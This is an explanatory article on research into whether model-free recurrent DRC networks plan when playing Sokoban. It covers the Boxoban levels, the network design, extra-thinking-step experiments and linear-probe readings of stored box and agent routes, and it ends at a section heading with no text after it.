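# Planning in model-free recurrent agents that play Sokoban

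## Sokoban, the network and what planning means

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares. Researchers use it to test programs that plan, because one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a neural network to play the game by trial and error, without giving it a planning procedure or a description of the rules. Its play still looked planned, since it solved nearly all of the ordinary levels it had not trained on, and it solved more of the difficult ones if it had to wait a few steps before its first move.

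Two groups have since trained networks of the same design to study how they work internally. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied one at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another, mainly at the University of Cambridge. The two networks are called the "FAR.AI agent" and the "Cambridge agent" below. Both groups wanted to know whether anything inside the network counts as planning, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines planning.

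### The game

The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond is free. If a wall or another box is there, neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes. The level is solved when every target square has a box on it, and any box can go on any target.

Here is a small level in the text notation that Sokoban players use. The symbol `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` a box and `.` a target.

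```
#######
#     #
# @$ .#
#     #
#######
```

Two steps to the right solve the level. If the player instead steps down, right and then up, the last step pushes the box against the top wall. To push it back down, the player would have to stand above it, where there is only wall. The box can now move only left and right along the top row, which does not contain the target. The level can no longer be solved, even though the player can still walk around and push the box. Such a position is called a deadlock. With four boxes, deadlocks are harder to foresee, because a box on one target can block the only way to another.

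Joseph Culberson proved in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) that Sokoban is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. For any Turing machine with a finite tape, Culberson showed how to build a Sokoban puzzle that has a solution exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input. The number of moves in the solution grows in proportion to the length of the tape input plus the machine's running time. Since a machine with a short tape can run for exponentially many steps, some puzzles have solutions that are enormously long relative to the size of their boards. Dorit Dor and Uri Zwick had already proved a weaker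 result, that Sokoban is NP-hard, according to the web page *Pushing Blocks*.

Nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But the theorem is about boards of unlimited size, so it does not imply that any particular ten-by-ten level is hard, and many are easy.

### The Boxoban levels

Most of the experiments use Boxoban, a set of levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels*. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost ring is always wall, so the playable area is 8×8. A program generates the layouts at random, and the basic "unfiltered" training set contains 900,000 of them. With so many layouts, an agent cannot get far by memorizing the right move for each picture.

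Guez and colleagues also made a medium and a hard set, using trained networks to filter the levels. For the medium set, they trained a small version of their network, with its memory erased at every step, which could solve about 95% of ordinary levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those that this network failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained the full-sized network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85%. They then ran it on a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

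The medium set has 450,000 levels for training and 50,000 held back. Guez and colleagues list 100,000 unfiltered test levels, but the released files, which DeepMind's *Boxoban Sokoban levels* reproduces, have 100,000 unfiltered levels under "valid" and a separate "test" folder of 1,000. The FAR.AI scores on unfiltered levels are for the 1,000 levels in the "test" folder.

"Medium" and "hard" therefore mean hard for a particular network, not that the solution is long or that a conventional solver would have to do more work. A few levels in the unfiltered set are as hard as any in the other two. The choice of network used to filter the levels may also affect later results. The network that selected the medium levels had no memory from one step to the next, so the selection probably favours levels on which memory helps. When a network with memory does better on medium levels given extra time,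 it does so on levels chosen partly because a network without memory had failed them.

### Learning without a model

A conventional planning program for Sokoban combines a model of the game, which takes a position and a move and returns the next position, with a search procedure, which uses the model to try out moves without making them. Bush and colleagues sort well-known agents by where these parts come from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is given the exact rules and a handwritten search. MuZero, its successor, uses a similar search but learns its model from experience. The imagination-augmented agent, or I2A, learns both its model and part of its search. All three are model-based agents.

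A model-free agent learns from reward alone, with no built-in or separately trained model of how the environment responds to its actions. Before 2019, several groups had trained model-free networks whose architecture copied the structure of a planning algorithm, such as tree search. Guez and colleagues used only standard network components. The term "model-free" describes how an agent is built and trained, so the agent may still learn something like a model of the game in its weights.

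The agent learns only from the reward. In the 2019 set-up, it gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 points for every step. The game stops after 120 steps.

All three groups used actor-critic training, in which the network has two outputs. The actor, or policy, gives a probability to each possible move. The critic estimates the return, that is, the sum of all future rewards with later rewards counting for less:

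$$G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} R_{t'}$$

Here $R_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. After a stretch of play, the learning algorithm compares an estimate of the return, $g_t$, with the value $v_t$ that the critic had predicted. If things went better than predicted, the algorithm makes the chosen move $a_t$ more likely in similar situations, and if they went worse, less likely. In symbols, it shifts the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

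$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the move. The critic meanwhile learns to predict returns more accurately. The particular algorithm, IMPALA, runs many games in parallel and corrects for the fact that some of them used slightly outdated weights. All three groups let it adjust the network over stretches of 20 steps at a time.

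This update doesn't refer to routes or to moves further ahead, but it penalizes delay by more than the step penalty alone. All three groups set $\gamma$ to 0.97, so a 10-point bonus 30 steps away counts for about 4 points. Delaying it by one more step reduces that value by about 0.12 points, in addition to the step penalty.

### The network, part by part

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A DRC(D,N) network has D layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3).

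**Encoder.** The network first encodes the picture of the board by convolution. A kernel, which is a small block of weights, slides over the board and computes a weighted sum of the values in and around each square. This produces 32 grids called channels, each with one number per square. Guez and colleagues used an 80×80 colour picture, which their encoder shrinks to 10×10. The FAR.AI agent gets a picture with one coloured pixel per square, so its encoder doesn't need to shrink it.

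**Memory with gates.** Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a grid-shaped variant of the long short-term memory unit (LSTM), a standard component for processing sequences. A layer keeps two sets of 32 channels: a cell state $c$, which stores information, and an output $h$, which other parts of the network can read. Four intermediate quantities, called gates, determine how these change. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give the equations for the FAR.AI agent. For layer $d$ on run $n$, each gate starts from a sum of the same form:

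$$z_g = W_{ge} * e_t + W_{g1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{g2} * h_{d}^{n-1} + b_g \qquad \text{for } g = i, j, f, o$$

The star stands for convolution with a 3×3 kernel. The sum thus combines the encoded board $e_t$, the output of the layer below and the layer's own output from the previous run, plus a constant. The gates are then

$$i = \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o)$$

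where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ into the range from −1 to 1. The new memory and output follow by multiplication square by square (written $\odot$):

$$c_d^{n} = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad h_d^{n} = o \odot \tanh(c_d^{n})$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the cell state is 0.5 at one square in one channel. With $f = 0.9$, the layer keeps 0.45 of it. If the proposed new content is $i = 0.8$ and the share to let in is $j = 0.5$, the layer adds 0.40, so the cell state becomes 0.85. The $\tanh$ of this is about 0.69, and with $o = 0.6$ the output is about 0.41. With $o = -0.6$, which the FAR.AI agent allows, the output would be about −0.41. In the 2019 design, $o$ goes through $\sigma$ and cannot be negative, so the output always has the same sign as the cell state.

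**Layers and ticks.** A tick is one pass through all the layers. DRC(3,3) has three layers and performs three ticks for each step in the game. Each layer has its own weights and reuses them on every tick, so extra ticks add computation without adding parameters.

**Feedback from top to bottom.** The first layer has no layer below it. In place of that missing input, it receives the output of the last layer from the previous tick. This is why DRC(3,3) performs nine layers of computation in sequence before each move. Within a tick, layer 2 needs the result of layer 1, and layer 3 needs the result of layer 2. When the next tick begins, layer 1 needs the result that layer 3 has just produced. Every computation has to wait for the one before it:

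$$h_1^1 \to h_2^1 \to h_3^1 \to h_1^2 \to h_2^2 \to h_3^2 \to h_1^3 \to h_2^3 \to h_3^3$$

Without the feedback connection, the network still performs all nine computations, but some of them could run in parallel. The longest chain of computations that each depend on the previous one then has only $D + N - 1 = 5$ steps. When Guez and colleagues removed the connection, final performance was only slightly lower, but it varied more between training runs.

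The state also carries over from one game step to the next, so by the time the agent chooses its fifth move, 45 layers of computation have run in sequence. On a thinking step, the agent sees the same observation again and the environment does not carry out the agent's move. This adds nine layers of computation without changing the board.

Each recurrent layer uses a 3×3 kernel, which covers only a square and its immediate neighbours, so it passes information one square further. Information can therefore travel at most nine squares per move. That is enough to cross the playable area in a straight line, but the network would need several moves' worth of computation to trace a winding route of thirty squares one square at a time.

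**Pool-and-inject** gives the network a shortcut for some kinds of information. For each channel, the network takes the mean and the maximum over the entire board, combines them with learned weights, and sends the result to every square on the next tick. The result can show that a channel is active somewhere, but not where. Guez and colleagues found that without pool-and-inject, the network learns more slowly at first but reaches the same level of performance. Each layer also receives a grid with ones along the edge and zeros inside, because a convolution treats all squares alike and would otherwise have trouble detecting where the board ends.

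**Head.** After the last tick, the network flattens the output of layer 3 into a single list of numbers. A fully connected layer with 256 units takes this list as input, and the network computes the move probabilities and the critic's estimate from these units' outputs.

The FAR.AI agent has 1,285,125 parameters, with 17,984 in the encoder, 446,400 in the three recurrent layers and 820,741, almost two thirds, in the head. The encoder and recurrent layers could run on a board of any size, but the head takes a list of fixed length, which ties the network to one board size. Guez and colleagues printed a total of about 2.04 million for their own DRC(3,3). When Taufeeque and colleagues asked them about it, they learned that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the printed counts were typographical errors.

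### Two networks of the same design

The FAR.AI and Cambridge agents are both DRC(3,3) networks with 32 channels per layer, trained on the 900,000 unfiltered Boxoban levels. The two groups made different choices in other respects.

| | FAR.AI agent | Cambridge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main studies | Taufeeque and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
| What it observes | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 8×8 grid without the outer wall; seven yes-or-no entries per square, one for each possible content |
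| Actions | Four moves | Four moves, or staying still |
| Cost of a step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Training | 2.003 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| Size | 3 layers, 3 ticks, 1.29 million parameters | 3 layers, 3 ticks |
| Levels solved | 99.3% of unfiltered test levels, 76.6% of medium validation levels | 97.3% of unfiltered test levels |

The gap in unfiltered scores is about what we would expect from the difference in training time. Taufeeque and colleagues' FAR.AI agent solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels after 100 million steps and 97.9% after 500 million, so the Cambridge agent's 97.3% after 250 million steps falls in between. Over the same interval, the FAR.AI agent's medium score rose much more, from 47.9% to 66.6%, and it gained another ten points by the end of training. So the two agents may differ more in ability than their unfiltered scores suggest.

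The two studies differ in input, actions, step penalty and training time, so a disagreement between their findings is hard to trace to any one of these differences. Agreement is more informative because it holds despite all of them. The research groups overlapped, however, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of both studies.

### What would count as planning

Textbook definitions of planning usually require an agent to deliberate with a model, looking at possible future situations before it picks an action. A model-free agent almost automatically fails such a definition. Guez and colleagues object that this emphasizes the mechanism too much. A deep network that had learned to copy a real planner's choices almost perfectly would act with the same foresight, and they ask whether a definition should exclude it.

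"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) favours using behaviour to judge whether an agent plans, and proposes three signs. The agent should generalize to new situations in an environment with too many layouts to memorize. It should learn from relatively little data. It should also perform better when given more time to think, especially when mistakes cannot be undone.

Things other than planning could also produce these marks. A network that was merely very good at recognizing useful local patterns might generalize well and learn quickly too. The benefit from extra time is harder to explain without planning, but it is not conclusive. A network that computed only its next move, and needed several passes to settle on it, would gain from extra time yet contain no information about the move after next. Bush and colleagues raise the same worry when they ask whether the DRC's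 behaviour might come from complex learned heuristics.

Their own definition concerns decision-time planning, which means planning in order to choose the present action. (Some agents also use a model in the background, to improve their policy during training, and Bush and colleagues set this aside.) A plan, for them, is a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

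1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. these plans influence what it does.

This definition is close to the usual one in reinforcement learning, except that the agent may predict consequences in any way and does not need an explicit model. The second condition, evaluation, is the hardest to define precisely. Bush and colleagues count avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of evaluation. By that standard, a network that forms a route running into a wall and then revises it has evaluated the route, even if it never computes scores to compare routes. Readers who think of planning as a comparison between scored alternatives will find this standard too weak.

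Taufeeque and colleagues deal with the problem by defining plans and search separately. A plan is simply the sequence of future actions, $\{a_t : t > t_0\}$. That alone is not much to ask: in a game without chance, any agent with a fixed way of choosing moves has a determinate future, whether or not it has computed any of it. The more demanding notion is a causally represented plan. Let $z_t$ be the internal state of the network at time $t$, let $s_k$ be a hypothetical later state of the game, and let $m$ be a simple model such as logistic regression. The network causally represents its plan if two things hold:

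- **Prediction.** The simple model can read the later actions from the present internal state with sufficient accuracy, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$ on average for $k > t$.
- **Causality.** If one edits $z_t$, the actions change in the way that $m$ predicts.

The model $m$, called a probe, has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the solution from the board itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the network. The causality condition is needed because a probe can also predict moves from information that isn't a plan. For example, wall positions make some box movements much more likely than others, so a probe could predict many moves from a part of the state that records only walls. Editing the state to change the probe's answer would then have no systematic effect on the agent's moves.

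The same paper uses "search" to mean generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. The evaluation may rely on rules of thumb, and the plans need not specify exact future positions, but the network must contain competing plans and choose among them. In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues list what a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model that determines which states an action can reach, a heuristic for deciding which states to explore, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end.

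The same agent can count as planning under one of these definitions but not under another. Suppose a network uses a fixed rule to pick a single route from each box to a target, and then follows it. If a probe can read the route and editing it changes how the network plays, the network has a causally represented plan, but it does not search. If it also repairs the route when it meets an obstacle, it arguably satisfies Bush and colleagues' conditions as well, even though it has no rival plans to choose between. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance between their own network and a search that runs from boxes and targets at once, while Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that theirs does not search in the sense they define.

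## The 2019 experiments with extra thinking steps

The evidence for the original claim that a model-free network can plan was entirely behavioural. Guez and colleagues compared DRC agents with other designs, cut the number of training levels, added boxes, and forced trained agents to wait before moving. Both later groups repeated the waiting experiment.

### Scores against other networks

Guez and colleagues trained six other kinds of network on Sokoban, three of them with a built-in planning structure. The table gives the share of unseen, unfiltered levels that each network solved early in training and after 1 billion steps.

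| Network | Design | Built-in planning structure | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory, three layers, three ticks | No | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, no memory | No | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network, no memory | No | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates play 15 steps ahead with a learned model | Yes | 21% | 84% |
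| Flat LSTM | Three layers, three ticks, but each layer's memory is a plain list of numbers with no grid | No | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Builds a small tree of predicted future states | Yes | 1% | 57% |
| VIN (value iteration network) | Repeatedly updates value estimates across the board, like the planning algorithm it is named after | Yes | 12% | 56% |

All three networks with built-in planning finished behind the plain CNN, and each result has a partial explanation. I2A's original paper had reported 90%, and Guez and colleagues attributed their lower figure to differences in training. They used a fixed set of levels, whereas the original work generated new ones continually, and they trained I2A's model alongside the policy instead of beforehand. ATreeC's tree was only two or three moves deep, while the median solution to an unfiltered training level is 30 moves long.

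The VIN was designed to find a route through a fixed maze. After 1 million steps on a navigation task of that kind, it solved 80% of levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 30%. After 10 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% and the VIN solved 97%. Sokoban suits the VIN less well because every push changes which squares are free. Guez and colleagues tried 102 combinations of settings for the VIN on Sokoban and averaged the five best runs, so a lack of tuning probably does not explain its low score.

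These results show that a network doesn't need built-in planning to play Sokoban well. DRC(3,3) solves 99% of the levels, but a CNN with no memory solves 92% of them and a ResNet solves 96%, so the results are weak evidence that DRC(3,3) plans. Either the other two networks also do something like planning in a single pass, or most unfiltered levels don't require planning.

Guez and colleagues also tried other ways to arrange the DRC's nine layers of computation per move. DRC(9,1), which runs nine separate layers once, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but eventually reached a similar level. DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times, did worse. It has only as many parameters as DRC(1,1), so repetition did not fully make up for having fewer weights.

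### Fewer levels, more boxes and harder puzzles

An agent that works out routes for itself should not need to see many levels. To test this, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels, replaying the smaller sets many times. They measured the generalization gap, the percentage of training levels solved minus the percentage of test levels solved. With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1).

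This result is surprising, since one might expect the larger network to memorize more. But it doesn't show that planning caused the better generalization, because DRC(3,3) also has around 300,000 more parameters than DRC(1,1) and does about three times as much computation, and either could help it generalize for other reasons. Guez and colleagues also trained both networks to imitate an expert player, without rewards. DRC(3,3) again generalized better, although the two networks made similar numbers of errors on small training sets. The advantage therefore seems to come from the architecture and not to depend on learning by trial and error.

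Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on their training levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels for the agent to start earning rewards and progress to harder ones. An agent that never solves a level by chance gets no 10-point bonus to learn from, however often it replays the level.

In another test, agents trained with four boxes played levels with up to seven on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, the success rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5 points but stayed above 90%, while that of DRC(1,1) fell by 18.5 points to below 80%. The original I2A paper had reported a loss of 34 points in the same set-up. This test gives better evidence of planning than the ordinary test score, because the agents had never trained on such crowded boards. Still, a network could pass it with good local rules for pushing one box past another, if those rules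 did not depend on the total number of boxes.

The only comparison with an explicit search used the hard levels. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(9,1) on medium levels, and after 1 billion training steps it solved 94% of them, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). On the hard set, it solved 80% of levels in less than 48 minutes. Levin Tree Search, which tries out sequences of moves in an order guided by a policy network, here a DRC(1,1), solved 94% in 10 hours. If both ran on all 3,332 hard levels, the network took under a second per level on average and the search about 11 seconds. The hard set may have put the network at a disadvantage, since it consists of levels that a similar network had failed to solve.

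### Waiting before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested whether their networks could use extra time. They ran five DRC networks, already trained on unfiltered levels, on the same 5,000 medium levels and forced each network to take up to ten thinking steps at the start of a level. For DRC(3,3), ten steps add 90 layers of computation before the first real move.

The DRC networks solved about 5% more of the levels with the extra steps. A flat LSTM with one layer and one tick did not improve, even though it also has a memory that it can update while waiting. So having a memory is not enough to benefit from the wait. But the flat LSTM is a limited control, because even the version with three layers and three ticks solved only 74% of unfiltered levels, and a network that plays badly may have little to work out during the wait.

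Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same effect in the FAR.AI agent. Six thinking steps let it solve another 4.7% of medium levels, while longer waits, up to 16 steps, helped slightly less. Bush and colleagues gave the Cambridge agent up to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and it improved on both. That agent always takes the move it rates highest, so its improvement can't be due to luck in sampling moves.

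The net gain of 4.7% combines levels gained and levels lost. With six thinking steps, the FAR.AI agent solved 6.87% of all levels after failing them without waiting, and failed 2.23% that it had previously solved. Since it originally failed 23.4% of the levels, waiting turned about three in ten of its failures into successes and about three in a hundred of its successes into failures. The agent gained about three times as many levels as it lost, whereas we would expect roughly equal numbers if waiting had only disturbed its play at random.

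Waiting also changed how efficiently the agent solved some levels that it could solve with or without waiting. Its return rose on 19.0% of all levels, stayed the same on 50.2% and fell on 5.3%. These figures apparently exclude the penalty for the waiting steps, because otherwise so many returns could hardly have stayed the same.

Discounting is a likely reason that training did not teach the agents to wait, even though waiting can help them solve levels. Waiting six steps reduces the value of all later rewards by about 17%. For the FAR.AI agent, six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6% to about 81.3%, a relative gain of only 6%. The possible gain is even smaller on unfiltered levels, which the agent trained on and nearly always solves. Waiting would therefore increase the agent's discounted return only if the agent could reserve it for the levels that need it,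 and its pacing may be a way of doing this.

### What the agent does differently after waiting

The levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps at which the agent first solved them, and the average length of the shortest solution rose with the number of steps. (The amount of work that a conventional search program, A*, had to do on a level did not predict the benefit in the same way.)

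In the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none, it placed its first box about four steps earlier without thinking steps than in its successful attempt. It also placed the second and third boxes too early. Discounting favors earning a point sooner, but a box placed early may block the way for another one.

Part of this difference arises because the forced wait prevents rash pushes in the first few moves. But even without thinking steps, the agent took more than six steps on average to place its first box. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that in many levels the extra time let the network find a better solution, rather than only preventing an immediate mistake.

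One of their case studies shows how the order of pushes can matter. In the successful solution, three of the boxes, A, B and C, end up on targets a, b and c respectively.

1. Without waiting, the agent starts by pushing C one square to the right.
2. It then goes back to push A towards a.
3. B can now no longer reach b, so the level is lost.

After six thinking steps, the agent pushes A onto a first, which leaves enough room to push B onto b and then C onto c. The first push of C does no obvious damage, and seeing why it is a mistake requires considering where A will go and what space B will need afterwards. Planning is supposed to provide this kind of foresight, but a single example can't show how the network arrived at the better order.

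The agent solved another level both with and without thinking steps, but it used more moves with them. Without thinking steps, it moved box C out of the way, pushed A and B onto their targets, and finished C and D on the way back. With six thinking steps, it began with B, then had to walk back for A before dealing with C and D.

### How the benefit develops during training

Throughout training, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the agent's success with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared in the first 70 million steps of training, about 3.5% of the run. Bush and colleagues tested the Cambridge agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, and it too began to benefit from extra time during this period. Both agents developed this ability as they learned to play, without being trained with forced waits.

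After the first 70 million steps, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the FAR.AI agent may have learned better heuristics for medium levels, so that it needed less time to solve them. The agent also failed far fewer medium levels by the end of training, which left less room for improvement. The smaller benefit therefore doesn't imply that the agent had become worse at using extra time.

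### Does the benefit from waiting show planning?

One alternative explanation is that the extra steps may just give the network time to finish processing the board. Its memory is empty at the start of a level, and DRC(3,3) makes its first move after only three ticks.

Levels with longer solutions need more thinking steps. This counts against a fixed warm-up period, in which settling would take about the same time on every level, but it doesn't rule out settling in general. Settling could take longer on some boards than on others, because a level with a long solution probably has winding routes, and information needs more ticks to travel along them.

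Results from two other networks are also hard to interpret. Bush and colleagues gave five thinking steps to a DRC(9,1) and a DRC(1,9), each trained for 100 million steps. The DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels. The DRC(1,9) solved only an additional 0.8%, even though it had 45 extra ticks and the DRC(9,1) had five. We would expect roughly this result if settling were the main factor, since the DRC(1,9) already updates its memory nine times before its first move and the DRC(9,1) only once. However, the DRC(1,9) was also a much weaker player, solving 84.9% of unseen unfiltered levels compared with 94.2% for the DRC(9,1), so it may have been less able to use the extra time.

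Alternatively, the network may apply learned rules of thumb whose results improve over several passes. For example, a rule might favour pushing a box towards the nearest target unless another box will need the same corridor. The network might not detect the other box on the first pass, but a few passes later it would, and the agent would hold off pushing. Its play would then look less greedy.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider a version of this explanation in which the rules are limited by how much of the board the network can take into account at once. They argue against it on the grounds that pool-and-inject should make distance matter less, and that the ResNet plays worse despite taking in a much larger area in one pass. They regard this as only weak evidence. That seems right, because a rule about a blocked corridor would need a location, and pool-and-inject does not pass on locations.

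On 2.23% of levels, the FAR.AI agent succeeded without extra thinking steps but failed with them. This counts against the idea that the network runs a textbook search, because a search program that keeps the best solution it has found so far can't do worse with more time. The agent may overwrite a good route with a worse one, or long runs of identical pictures may be unusual enough in training to disrupt its memory. Neither possibility rules out planning, since a planner can also replace a good plan with a worse one.

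Researchers cannot tell from the number of solved levels whether a network stores a route for each box or only refines its choice of next move. The difference would be in the network's memory. If it stores routes, researchers could find a box's route there many moves before the agent pushes the box, and check whether the route improves while the agent waits.

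## Reading and changing the planned moves inside the network

Bush and colleagues at Cambridge and Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI trained linear probes on their networks' memories to look for stored routes, then edited the memories to see whether the agents would play differently. Both groups found that the network stores the directions in which the agent will push boxes, and that editing these directions changes how it plays. Editing the agent's own walking route nearly always worked for Bush and colleagues but mostly failed for Taufeeque and colleagues.

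### Linear probes and F1 scores

A linear probe takes a list of activations $g$ from the network and computes a weighted sum, or logit, for each possible answer $k$:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest logit. Researchers train it on examples with known answers, adjusting only its weights $w_k$ and leaving the network unchanged. Because the probe is simple, accurate predictions suggest that the activations already contain the answer in a fairly direct form.

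Accuracy is a poor way to grade these probes, because no box will ever leave most of the squares. Suppose that boxes will leave 10 squares out of 100, and that a probe answers "never" for all 100. It is right 90% of the time, but it has not found a single push. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the true cases that it finds:

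$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Bush and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each of five answers (up, down, left, right and never) and average the five scores to get the macro F1. In the example, the probe scores about 95% for "never" and zero for each direction, so its macro F1 is about 19%.

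Taufeeque and colleagues' definition also has a causality condition, because a probe can have a high F1 score even if the network doesn't use what the probe reads to choose moves. In a DRC, for example, the critic's estimate depends on how many steps remain, so the network might keep a record of its likely route that affects only the critic, while the policy chooses moves in some other way. A probe could still read the route just as well.

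### Two labels for every square

In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on that square and the ones near it, and a DRC's memory has one position for each square. Bush and colleagues therefore expected the network to store its plan square by square. They chose one label for boxes and one for the agent because nothing else moves, according to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the Cambridge study by one of its authors.

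Both groups use the same box label, which gives the direction in which a box will next leave the square, or "never" if no box will leave it again. Bush and colleagues' agent label gives the direction of the move that will next bring the agent onto the square. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their agent label as the same, but define it as the direction in which the agent will next leave the square.

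A single row of a level shows the difference:

```
# @$ .#
```

If the left wall is square 1, the player is on square 3, the box on 4 and the target on 6. The player solves the level by moving right twice. The box leaves squares 4 and 5, so their box label is "right", and every other square's is "never". The agent arrives on squares 4 and 5, so the Cambridge label is also "right" on those two squares. It leaves squares 3 and 4, so the FAR.AI label is "right" on those squares. The labels can also differ in direction where a route turns. If the agent steps up onto a square and then moves right, the Cambridge label for that square is "up" and the FAR.AI label is "right".

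Bush and colleagues compared both definitions on their own network. Probes given one square at a time predicted the agent's arrival moderately better than its departure. For boxes, they predicted departure slightly better than arrival. This fits the rules of the game, since the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. With the Cambridge labels, a push to the right labels the same square "right" for both the agent and the box.

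The labels describe what the agent goes on to do, so researchers can fill them in only after the episode ends. They also change at every step. After the first push in the example, no box will leave square 4 again, so the square's box label becomes "never".

Even a perfect set of labels would not be a complete plan. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, box directions don't specify the order in which the agent will move the boxes, or how it will walk from one to the next. If several boxes will cross the same square, the label records only the next one.

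### What the Cambridge probes could read

Bush and colleagues trained separate probes on the cell state of each layer, taken after the last of the three ticks. A "1×1" probe receives the 32 numbers at a single square and has 160 weights. A "3×3" probe also receives the numbers at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes on other ordinary Boxoban levels. For comparison, they also trained probes of the same two sizes on the raw picture of the board.

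The table shows macro F1, calculated from the scores that they give for each answer.

| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 1×1 | 80.2% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 22.6% |
| Agent, 3×3 | 88.5% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 46.2% |
| Box, 1×1 | 86.8% | 93.5% | 87.4% | 25.4% |
| Box, 3×3 | 93.7% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 52.3% |

The 1×1 probe on the raw board sees only what is on one square, so it does little better than answering "never" everywhere. The comparison shows that the network has combined information from other parts of the board and stored the result at the square concerned. But beating these probes is only weak evidence of planning, because a network could do so by combining information from a small neighbourhood without planning a whole route.

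Bush and colleagues describe the improvement from 1×1 to 3×3 probes as minimal, and conclude that the network stores each label at the matching position in its memory. The improvement is 1 to 8 percentage points when the probes read the network's memory, compared with 24 to 27 when they read the raw board. So most of the information is at the square itself, but the neighbouring squares add a fair amount, especially in layer 1. Probes covering 5×5 and 7×7 squares brought only small further gains.

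When Bush and colleagues applied the 1×1 probe to every square, they got a map of arrows. The arrows mostly formed connected paths, and the box arrows tended to lead from a particular box to a particular target. In some levels, the map contained a complete solution early in the episode. Many of the published maps come from moments when at least one layer held a complete plan, so they can't show how often complete plans occur. A probe that scores well on single squares can still leave gaps in a route. The layer 2 probe finds about 92% of box arrows, and if its errors were independent, it would recover all ten arrows of a ten-push route only 43% of the time.

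The maps had fewer mistakes in the box routes than in the walking routes, and most of the walking mistakes were on stretches where the agent was not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans how to move the boxes, then adds walking where necessary.

They also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. Each probe had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe, yet it did only somewhat better than a similar probe on the raw board. The network therefore doesn't seem to store a list of moves, at least not one that a linear probe can read. It stores something closer to a set of signposts, each giving the next move for a box or agent on a particular square. Because the next move depends on position, Taufeeque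 and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan lets the simple model use a hypothetical later position $s_k$ as well as the network's present state.

Probes can also show when the network learns to store these directions. Bush and colleagues trained new 1×1 probes on the early versions of the network that they had tested with thinking steps. Most of the rise in F1 happened early in this period, and F1 correlated strongly with how much a version gained from five thinking steps. But a network gets better at many things early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the stored directions.

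### Steering the Cambridge agent onto a longer route

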